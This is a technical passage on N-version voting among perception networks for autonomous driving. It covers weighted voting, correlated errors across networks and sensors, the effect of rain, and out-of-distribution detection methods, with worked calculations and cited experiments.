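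They also tested all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven networks. Under two-out-of-three voting, the best group scored 0.571, so none matched RetinaNet alone. This is a poor result for the most familiar form of redundancy, but it is partly due to how average precision is calculated. Average precision counts the most confident detections first, so a few phantoms with low confidence lower the score only slightly, whereas a real object that the voter discards is lost at every threshold. The score therefore tends to favour the affirmative rule, and it gives no extra weight to a phantom that would make the car brake.

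The experiment with shifted cameras gave worse results. Coverage rose from 0.806 with one camera to 0.903 with five, but mAP fell under all three rules, from 0.522 to 0.374 under consensus. Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the central one. They attribute the drop in mAP to objects that appear displaced or partly hidden from the side.

The cameras' different positions could alone explain much of it, if the voter compared pixel positions without correcting for them. Two parallel cameras 30 centimetres apart, the smallest spacing in the test, see an object displaced by the equivalent of 30 centimetres at any distance. That is 60 per cent of the width of a box around a pedestrian half a metre wide, so two perfect boxes would have an IoU of 0.25 and fail to match. The boxes around a car 1.8 metres wide would still match, with an IoU of 0.71. A designer who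 wants several cameras to vote should therefore convert their detections to common positions on the road before comparing them.

Designers also have to choose which networks to combine. Networks with different architectures shared fewer errors. FCOS and SSD together had a coverage of 0.929, compared with 0.845 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family. Three YOLO networks together reached only 0.869. Across the 35 groups of three, coverage had a correlation of 0.61 with mAP under consensus, while certainty had almost no correlation with it.

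Nagao and Machida recommend extending a pair with a network that has low certainty when combined with each member. By this method, RT-DETR is the best addition to FCOS and SSD, and the resulting group has the highest coverage of any three networks, 0.947. But that group ranks only tenth by mAP under two-out-of-three voting. The best group is RetinaNet, FCOS and RT-DETR, which were also the three strongest of the five networks that Nagao and Machida scored individually. Diversity helps a majority vote only if at least two of the networks are usually right, so designers should use coverage to rule out networks that are too similar and then test the actual vote.

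All these figures come from one simulated town. Patel and Jung used recordings from real roads, but their four lidar networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting values. After the three-out-of-four vote, the system found 86 per cent of the annotated cars in KITTI, a German dataset, but only 40 per cent in nuScenes, where the count included cars at any distance, however well hidden. In nuScenes, 33 per cent of the accepted boxes were wrong in clear weather and 42 per cent in rain. These errors include misplaced boxes as well as boxes where there was no car, and each network could vote with a confidence as low as 0.1. Even so, agreement among three similar networks was weak evidence that a car was there.

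### When should some votes count for more?

If one network is clearly better than the others, equal votes may waste its advantage. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) weight each network's vote by how dangerous its errors are. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on German traffic signs. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half to evaluate the vote.

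They graded every possible confusion between two signs. Reading a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing is harmless and counts 0 points. An error with minor effects counts 1 point, and one that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, counts 10. A network's risk score is its average number of points per image, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that score. The risk scores were about 0.087 for AlexNet, 0.036 for VGG16 and 0.019 for EfficientNetB0, which gave weights of 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573.

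The simplest weighted vote adds up the weights behind each label. With these numbers, EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so its label always wins, and the other two networks have no effect even when they agree on a different label. In a second experiment with a new division of the images, the weighted vote had exactly the same accuracy and error counts as EfficientNetB0 alone.

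Soft voting avoids this by multiplying each network's confidence percentage for a label by the network's weight and adding the results. Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives 55 per cent to "80" and 45 per cent to "30", while the other two networks each give 95 per cent to "30" and 5 per cent to "80". The total is 0.66 for "30" and 0.34 for "80", so the voter outputs "30" even though EfficientNetB0 gave "80" the higher percentage. The method relies on these confidence scores, which can be high for a wrong answer.

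| Method | Accuracy, first and second experiment | Severe errors, first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13%, 98.16% | 17, 16 |
| Majority voting | 97.88%, 97.89% | 17, 16 |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.32%, 98.34% | 14, 15 |
| Soft voting, safety weights | 98.40%, 98.35% | 11, 14 |

Soft voting with safety weights made the fewest severe errors both times, but among more than 6,000 images, it made six fewer than majority voting the first time and two fewer the second. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because Gao and colleagues used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, when all three disagreed.

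In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to propose weights for the three networks, and it gave 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419. Any two of these outweigh the third, so weighted voting gives the same result as majority voting, except that EfficientNetB0 decides when all three disagree. That change alone raised accuracy in the first experiment from 97.88 to 98.24 per cent and cut severe errors from 17 to 15. A car does not have to settle ties, since it can treat the lack of a majority as a reason for caution.

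There is a mathematical answer to how much weight each voter deserves. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider voters who err independently and choose between two equally likely options. If a voter is right with probability p, the best weight is proportional to

log[p / (1 − p)].

Suppose three voters are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. The third voter's weight is greater than the combined weight of the other two, so the best rule is to let the third decide alone. That rule is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for a majority vote. If the first voter improves to 65 per cent, majority voting becomes the best rule, at 71.9 per cent.

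The formula gives AlexNet a weight of 0.26, VGG16 0.35 and EfficientNetB0 0.39 when applied to the accuracies that Gao and colleagues measured while setting their own weights. With these weights, no network could outvote the other two. The comparison is rough because the networks choose among many more than two traffic signs and the formula ignores how severe an error is. Still, if the networks err independently, differences in accuracy of a few percentage points do not justify giving one good network control over two others. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters that tend to err together as a bloc with a single weight, so three YOLO networks might share one vote.

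Designers must also estimate p from tests, which is hardest for accurate networks. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that the estimated weights come close to the ideal ones when the number of tests multiplied by the error rate is large. A network that errs on one image in a thousand may make no errors in a thousand tests, and the formula then gives it an infinite weight.

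The case for unequal votes is stronger when conditions affect the detectors differently. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) combined a camera network and a lidar network for pedestrian detection. They added artificial fog to real recordings. When visibility fell to 30 metres, the lidar network's average precision dropped from 0.45 to 0.20, while the camera network's dropped only from 0.43 to 0.37. A fixed formula for combining the two scored 0.43 in this fog, and a version that adjusted each sensor's contribution according to the surroundings of each detection scored 0.50. Over clear weather and all levels of fog, the fixed formula scored 0.49 and the adjusted version scored 0.56.

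The adjusting network was trained on the same kind of artificial fog, and Venkatachalam and colleagues leave real-world bad weather to future work. The network also estimates the conditions from the camera image alone, so water on the lens could corrupt both the camera's detections and the weights that should compensate for errors in them.

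## How much does voting help when networks share the same errors?

Suppose that each of three networks gives a wrong answer on one frame in a hundred, so that p = 0.01. If the networks err independently, the formula for triple redundancy puts the probability that at least two are wrong at

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298.

Voting would then cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, a 34-fold improvement.

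Now suppose that a tenth of each network's errors have a common cause, such as a wet lens, that makes all three networks fail at once. These shared errors make the vote wrong on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the frames. The other nine-tenths of the errors still occur independently, at a rate of 0.009 per network, and add about 3 × 0.009² = 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the rate for independent errors, so the improvement shrinks from 34-fold to eightfold.

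Reliability engineers call the fraction of errors shared by all the networks the beta factor. If it is a tenth, majority voting can reduce the error rate at most tenfold, however many networks vote. Making each network more accurate doesn't remove this limit. If each network's error rate p falls to 0.001 and a tenth of the errors are still shared, the vote is wrong on about 0.0001 of the frames, again a tenth of the rate for one network. With three independent networks, the vote would be wrong on about 0.000003 of the frames.

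### Correlated errors

The beta factor assumes that an error is either private to one network or common to all of them. Real overlaps are messier, and researchers usually describe them by a correlation. Score each network 1 on a frame where it is wrong and 0 where it is right. For two networks with the same error rate p, the correlation of these scores is

ρ = [P(both wrong) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)].

The top line is the amount by which shared errors exceed what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the largest excess possible. A correlation of 0 means that the networks err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. Rearranging the formula gives

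P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p².

If two networks each err on 1% of frames (p = 0.01) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both are wrong on 0.604% of frames, about 60 times the rate for independent networks. Even a weak correlation matters when p is small. If each network errs once in 10,000 frames, a correlation of only 0.01 makes them fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

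*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the same approximation but defines a system failure as all the networks being wrong at once. That definition suits a car that brakes when any one network reports a pedestrian. A two-out-of-three vote can fail while one network is right, so the formula does not give the vote's failure rate.

The correlation between pairs of networks' errors also doesn't determine how much voting helps. The table shows two ways three networks could err over 100,000 frames. In both, each network is wrong on 1,000 frames and each pair shares 604 errors, a correlation of 0.6.

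| Frames | All shared errors coincide | Most shared errors involve only two networks |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 604 | 208 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 1,188 |
| Exactly one wrong | 1,188 | 0 |
| At least two wrong | 604 | 1,396 |

With p = 0.01, ρ = 0.6 and the same correlation for all three pairs, the vote can therefore fail on anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the frames, compared with 1 per cent for a single network. At this error rate, voting can be worse than using one network whenever the correlation is between about one third and one. Its failure rate can't be more than one and a half times that of a single network, because each failed vote requires at least two errors and the three networks make only 3,000 errors in total.

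The right-hand column describes an unusual set of networks, none of which ever errs alone. If some images are hard, all three networks will tend to fail on them, which moves the result towards the left-hand column. Engineers can't tell whether this happens from pairwise correlations alone; they have to count the frames on which two networks fail and those on which all three fail.

### Wrong answers that differ

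The calculations so far count frames on which at least two networks are wrong. If their wrong answers differ, there is no majority. If they match, the voter passes the wrong answer to the planner as a normal result.

If the networks err independently with p = 0.01, and networks that err together choose the same wrong label half the time, the vote produces a wrong majority on about 0.00015 of the frames. These frames count towards unsafe outputs. Another 0.00015 have no majority, which makes the car somewhat more cautious than necessary.

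When at least two of the three networks miss a pedestrian, the majority is always wrong, because every miss produces the same output: the pedestrian is absent from the list of detected objects. Networks that misread a sign can give different wrong answers, which don't necessarily form a majority. Missed objects are usually the most dangerous errors.

### Programs written apart

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before they used neural networks. N-version programming assumed that people who worked separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

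In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

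Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. Yet on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, including two tests on which eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

The students' mistakes help to explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. The same could hold for perception, since a cyclist half hidden by a van gives any network less visual information.

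Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

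*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports an argument Les Hatton made in 1997. Hatton accepted that the versions fail together too often but argued that three ordinary programs with a vote could still be more reliable than one excellent program built with the same effort. The original data give this some support. Across all possible groups of three, a two-out-of-three vote cut the failure rate of the 27 programs 19-fold on average. This is a large gain, although independent failures would have allowed a reduction of several hundredfold.

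Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the individual programs improved, but Littlewood and his co-authors disagree. When they removed the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, the gain first fell from 19-fold to sevenfold and later rose as high as 92-fold. In a second experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor failures, the gain ranged from twofold to 64-fold and was smallest in the conditions where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and his co-authors conclude that designers can't predict whether the gain will grow or shrink as programs improve, so they have to measure the dependence.

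That measurement becomes impractical for the most reliable systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace the experiment.

Two recent experiments replaced the human programmers with AI models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387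 for one program to 131 for three, and 68 per cent of all possible groups of three had no failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the actual gain from majority voting with the gain that would be possible if programs failed independently. The study used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Votes among three and five programs achieved 43 and 44 per cent of the possible gain, respectively. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30 per cent. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or rewording the task.

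In both the human and the AI experiments, voting among dependent programs helped, but much less than the textbook calculation predicts. Most of these studies count shared failures even when the wrong outputs differ, so some of the failed votes would have ended without a majority.

### Networks trained apart

Developers can control how neural networks differ more precisely than a university can control how its students differ. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and varied the training data, the architecture, and the rule for drawing the random starting weights. The tasks were to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and to sort the tiny colour photographs of CIFAR10 into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The table gives averages over ten runs.

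| Difference between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, letters | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of starting weights only | 0.71 | 0.73 | 91.2% | 72.3% |
| Rule for starting weights | 0.71 | 0.74 | 91.2% | 72.2% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 | 91.1% | 72.1% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 | 89.7% | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 | 89.6% | 66.3% |

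Separate training data reduced the correlation, and the other two changes made almost no difference. With all three changes, the correlation was still 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. For letters, this means that when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for independent networks. The networks with separate data were also less accurate, even though every network in the comparison was trained on only half of the available images.

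The networks' errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight groups by how evenly the networks spread their softmax percentages over the classes. In the most confident group, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, even for pairs of networks that differed in every respect. For those pairs, it was between 0.23 and 0.27 in the least confident group. Mislabelled test images may account for part of this, because networks that classify them correctly are all scored as wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on confidence to expose shared errors.

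The researchers next tried to train the networks to err independently. Whenever one network of a pair was wrong, an extra penalty discouraged the other from giving weight to the same wrong label. On the letters, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent, though the individual networks did slightly worse. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to about 72 per cent.

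Reducing the correlation between the networks' errors is not worth such a large loss of accuracy. By the formula for joint failure, two networks that each err on 28 per cent of images are both wrong on 7.8 per cent of them, even if their errors are completely independent. Two networks that each err on 9 per cent, with an error correlation of 0.71, are both wrong on 6.6 per cent.

In groups of five ordinarily trained networks, majority voting barely improved accuracy on the letters because the networks shared so many errors. Each network was right about 91 per cent of the time, and at least three of the five were right 92 per cent of the time. All five were wrong on about 4 per cent of the letters, which accounts for nearly half of each network's errors.

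Giving each network a different view of the same object helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to give each of five networks a picture from a different angle. The mean correlation was only 0.24. Individual networks were right 70 to 82 per cent of the time. Majority voting was right 82 per cent of the time, which matched the network with the best view and beat the average network by 7 percentage points. Adding up the networks' confidence percentages instead raised accuracy to 89 per cent.

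The networks and images were small, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Their "different architecture" had only one extra layer, whereas object detectors can differ much more. Nagao and Machida found broader coverage when they mixed model families in a driving simulator. They did not report correlations, but their figures allow an estimate. If the two networks in each pair err equally often, the correlation is about 0.7 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n and about 0.2 for FCOS and SSD. The second figure makes the mixed pair look somewhat better than it is, because a phantom that only one network reports counts as an error the other avoided. Even so, a substantial change of design seems to reduce shared errors in a way that an extra layer does not.

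### Camera and lidar on real roads

If different inputs reduce the overlap in errors, a camera network and a lidar network should share fewer errors than two networks fed by one camera. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to check this on real roads. The researchers ran one camera network and one lidar network on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of 187,544 annotated objects each network found. They do not calculate the correlation between the two networks' misses, but their counts are enough to calculate it.

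| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because they include distant and hidden objects and count a badly placed box as a miss. The correlation between the two sensors' errors is 0.40 over all distances, and about 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.49 for cars. The sensors' errors therefore overlap less than the networks' errors did in most of the experiments above, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

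Close to the car, two sensors miss few of the same objects, which helps emergency braking. Within 10 metres, each sensor missed about a sixth of the objects, but only one in nineteen was missed by both. Beyond 50 metres, small and faint objects are hard for both to detect, so a second sensor adds much less.

Cao and colleagues also found that the choice of sensor matters more for some objects than for others. In their results, 16.8 per cent of traffic cones were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks, because a cone reflects few laser points while a truck is a large target. Sensors can therefore complement each other for one kind of object and add little for another, which a single correlation for the whole system would hide.

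The study covers only missed objects, not phantom detections, and mainly uses one pair of detectors. With weaker camera networks, the proportions changed but the pattern across objects remained. The study does not analyse weather. The recordings have weather labels for whole scenes, and a label such as "rain" cannot explain why a camera found one pedestrian in a frame and missed another.

### Why rain defeats several kinds of diversity at once

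Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant components differ but give no figures, and the experiments supply some. New random starting weights or a small change of architecture reduce the correlation between errors only a little, while a large change of architecture may reduce it a lot. Separate training data helps, but the correlation can remain above one half. Different views and different sensors have given the lowest correlations on small images and on real roads.

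Rain can undo several of these measures at once. Three networks with different designs still receive the same smeared image if they share a wet lens. Separate training sets don't help if none of them contains much heavy rain. Using several cameras helps with drops on the lens, which land in different places on each, but the spray behind a lorry can hide a cyclist from all of them.

Even using different sensors offers only partial protection. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) studied camera, lidar and radar signals under controlled rain and fog, by day and by night. They note that bad weather can degrade all three. Radar holds up best, according to *All Weather Perception* (2016), but often cannot detect pedestrians.

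This weakness can cancel the benefit of voting even if the sensors err independently. Suppose that in heavy rain the camera and the lidar each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians and the radar misses half. The camera and lidar will miss the same pedestrian in 1 per cent of cases, and exactly one of them will miss in another 18 per cent. The radar also misses half of that 18 per cent, so a two-out-of-three vote misses 1 + 9 = 10 per cent of pedestrians, the same as the camera alone. The radar would be more useful as a source of tentative objects than as an equal voter on pedestrians.

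Rain also correlates the errors of networks that have nothing else in common. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why a shared environment has this effect on conventional software. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, so the only randomness is in which inputs it receives. Its error rate therefore depends on the environment, and a change in the environment can change the rate for every program at once. The same is true of trained networks with fixed weights.

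Suppose three networks each err on 10 per cent of rainy frames and 0.53 per cent of dry ones, and their errors are independent within each kind of weather. If 5 per cent of frames are rainy, each network's overall error rate is again 0.01. The majority vote is wrong on 2.8 per cent of rainy frames and 0.008 per cent of dry ones, or about 0.0015 of all frames. That is five times the 0.0003 for fully independent errors, even though the correlation between any two networks' errors across all frames is only about 0.04.

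About 95 per cent of the wrong votes occur in the rain, so an engineer who tested these networks mainly in dry weather would see almost no correlation between their errors and would expect voting to work nearly perfectly. A detector that raised an alarm on every rainy frame would flag all of the wrong votes in the rain, but 97 of every 100 alarms would be false because the vote is right on most rainy frames.

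## How does a detector recognise an unfamiliar image?

A useful out-of-distribution (OOD) detector must not raise an alarm on every rainy frame. It can base its score on the network's output, the network's internal values, an attempt to rebuild the image, or a second model that has learned when the network fails.

### New objects and changed conditions

An image can be unfamiliar because it contains a new kind of object, such as a mattress in the lane, or because it shows a familiar object under changed conditions, such as a cyclist in fog. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define both cases by what the training data contain. In a semantic case, like the mattress, the right label is missing from the training data, and usually only part of the image looks new. In a co-variate case, like the cyclist, the label is present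 but the image as a whole looks unlike the training images. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) describes a benchmark for co-variate cases, in which object detectors are trained only on clear daytime scenes and then tested in fog, rain, snow and night.

Under this definition, fog stops being unfamiliar once developers have trained the network on enough images of it. How unusual a scene seems to people doesn't matter. Schmidt and colleagues note that an older classification treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams.

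An overturned lorry falls in between, because the network was trained to recognise lorries but not in that position. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call this a semantic shift and also give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. Software that removes noise from an image can help with a faulty sensor or some bad weather, but it can't make an overturned lorry look like the lorries in the training images.

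The two cases also call for different scores. A distant mattress may cover one pixel in a thousand, so it barely changes a score averaged over the whole image. Fog alters almost every pixel, but each patch may still look normal, so a score computed patch by patch can miss it.

### Confidence in the output

The score that takes the least computation is the network's own confidence, meaning its highest softmax percentage. The detector raises an alarm if this is low. This fails on the mattress that the example network labelled "car" with 99.7 per cent confidence. Temperature scaling lowers that figure but helps only if it reduces confidence more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. In their 2018 ODIN method, Liang, Li and Srikant combined temperature scaling with small changes to the input image to widen this gap.

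Softmax also discards information. Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 give "car" 99.7 per cent, and so do scores of 18, 12 and 11, because the formula depends only on the differences between them. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level by using

log[exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))].

This value is about 8 for the first image and 18 for the second. If images of ordinary cars usually reach 18, the first image is suspicious, even though the percentages are identical for both.

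A further problem is that object detectors give confidence scores only for the boxes they report. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, warn that a badly degraded image may produce few boxes or none. If there are no boxes, an out-of-distribution detector that relies on low confidence scores cannot flag the image.

### Distance from the training images

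A detector can use the network's features instead of its final percentages. Features are the values the network computes on the way to its output. The front part of a perception network turns an image into a stack of maps, each showing where a certain pattern occurs. Schmidt and colleagues average each map into one number, so every image becomes a list of features. They then measure how far this list is from the lists for the training images.

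Suppose a network has only two features, although real networks have hundreds. On the training images, each feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The features tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.8. The network processes two new images, A with features (12, 12) and B with features (12, 8).

Both are 2.83 from the average in a straight line. But B combines a high first feature with a low second one, which rarely happens in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance d takes this into account. If u and v are the numbers of standard deviations by which the two features differ from their averages, then

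d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

For A, u and v are both 1, so d² = 0.4 ÷ 0.36 = 1.11 and d = 1.05. For B, u is 1 and v is −1, so d² = 3.6 ÷ 0.36 = 10 and d = 3.16. If the training features follow a bell-shaped distribution, 5 per cent of the training images have a distance above 2.45. With 2.45 as the threshold, B raises an alarm and A does not. For longer lists of features, the same calculation is

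d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z is the new image's list, μ is the average list and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together.

If the training images form one cluster for day and another for night, their average lies in the empty gap between the clusters, so a detector that measures distance from the average will treat an image in the gap as familiar. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by comparing the new image with individual training images. Schmidt and colleagues store the features of every training image and score a new image by its distance to the 50th closest one. Using the 50th instead of the closest prevents one odd training image from making similar images look familiar.

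Both methods use features that the network learned for another purpose. A network that has learned to find cars through haze may have features that hardly react to haze. Becker and colleagues therefore attach a small extra model to an object detector and train it to sort images by their degradation. They damage clean photographs with random combinations of blur, noise, compression and similar effects. Training pulls together the features of different photographs with the same damage and pushes them apart when the damage differs. An image's score is the distance between its features and the average features of the clean images, measured by the angle between them.

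### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network whose first half compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose second half rebuilds the image from that list. If it trains only on familiar images, it should rebuild those well and others badly. The usual score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

If three pixels have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.007. If three pixels of an unfamiliar object have brightnesses of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.097, about 14 times as high.

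*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of its authors had earlier used this method in the safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians. An autoencoder does not depend on the perception networks' features, which helps when those features are misleading. However, a blurred image has little detail and can be easy to rebuild, so damage to an image can lower its score. Becker and colleagues describe a similar weakness in models that estimate how probable an image is, which may rate a degraded image as more probable than a clean image of a new scene.

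### Predicting the network's failures

The three methods above measure how unusual an image is, not whether the network gets it wrong. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a separate model to predict the network's errors directly. They ran the object detector YOLOv8 on 64,115 photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and used 90 per cent of the photographs for training.

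The predictor receives YOLOv8's internal features and a summary of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. The predictor converts each input into a list of 64 numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity for safe photographs and lowers it for unsafe ones. In use, a similarity below 0.843 raises an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this threshold makes an alarm the default, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles.

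### From scores to alarms

Developers can set a threshold by computing scores for familiar images that they kept out of training. If they will accept false alarms on 1 per cent of such images, they choose the value that only 1 per cent of the scores exceed. Becker and colleagues set their threshold this way, using clean images, and keep it fixed, although they note that a change of camera may require a new one. A car needs a low false-alarm rate because, at 30 frames per second, a rate of 5 per cent produces 90 alarms a minute on an ordinary road, unless the system waits for several frames before raising an alarm.

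This procedure needs no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't measure how many of them the detector will miss. To find out, researchers test the detector on familiar and unfamiliar images together. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 6, 7, 9 |

A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that raise an alarm against the share of familiar ones that do, as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. There are 16 pairs here, and the unfamiliar image scores higher in all but one, where it scores 4 and the familiar image scores 5, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

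The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no car could use. The false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images. With only four unfamiliar images, catching 95 per cent means catching all four, so the threshold must be below 4. The familiar image that scored 5 then also triggers an alarm, which makes the false-alarm rate 25 per cent even though the AUROC is 0.94.

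### Results on road data

Early results on road images were discouraging. Henriksson and colleagues took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from Germany, and rejected pixels whose output had a large Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on new Cityscapes images but fell to between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K, which has images from the United States and Israel. The networks also made far more errors on BDD100K.

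Henriksson and colleagues also derived a threshold from an assumed safety requirement. The risk, defined as one minus the intersection over union (IoU), had to stay below 15 per cent, and the system had to keep at least half of the pixels. All three networks met both conditions on Cityscapes. On BDD100K, they could meet the risk limit only by rejecting more than 99 per cent of the pixels.

Schmidt and colleagues had much better results with whole images. They also used Cityscapes as the familiar data and compared their nearest-neighbour score with a simple alternative, the average pixel uncertainty in the output of the segmentation network Prior2Former.

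| Unfamiliar images | False alarms at 95% detection, nearest neighbour | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads (IDD) | 0.9% | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| German roads, other cameras (A2D2) | 0.9% | 0.999 | 0.185 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.2% | 0.999 | 0.449 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 5.4% | 0.989 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 62.0% | 0.851 | 0.660 |

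The average uncertainty was nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the network tended to be more certain about them than about familiar ones. Schmidt and colleagues explain that the uncertainty estimates react to small unknown objects but not to a change in the whole scene.

The near-perfect figures for the nearest-neighbour score need some caution. A2D2 shows ordinary German streets, yet the detector separated it from Cityscapes almost without error, so it may have recognised a different camera as much as a different scene. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that different cameras explain why the artificial rain scored slightly lower than the other datasets. When they added fog to the Cityscapes images, keeping the camera and streets the same, the false-alarm rate rose to 62 per cent.

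Much of that rate comes from thin fog, which does little harm. The next table uses another distance-based score, which fits several overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the training features. The visibilities in the table are rough conversions from the fog densities in the experiment.

| Visibility | False alarms at 95% detection | AUROC | Prior2Former's mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 m | 84% | 0.678 | 75.8% |
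| About 300 m | 45% | 0.872 | 73.6% |
| About 150 m | 7% | 0.985 | 68.5% |

The detector improved as the fog began to affect the network. But when Schmidt and colleagues added the densest fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, the false-alarm rate was 48 per cent instead of 7, so results from one set of streets may not hold on another.

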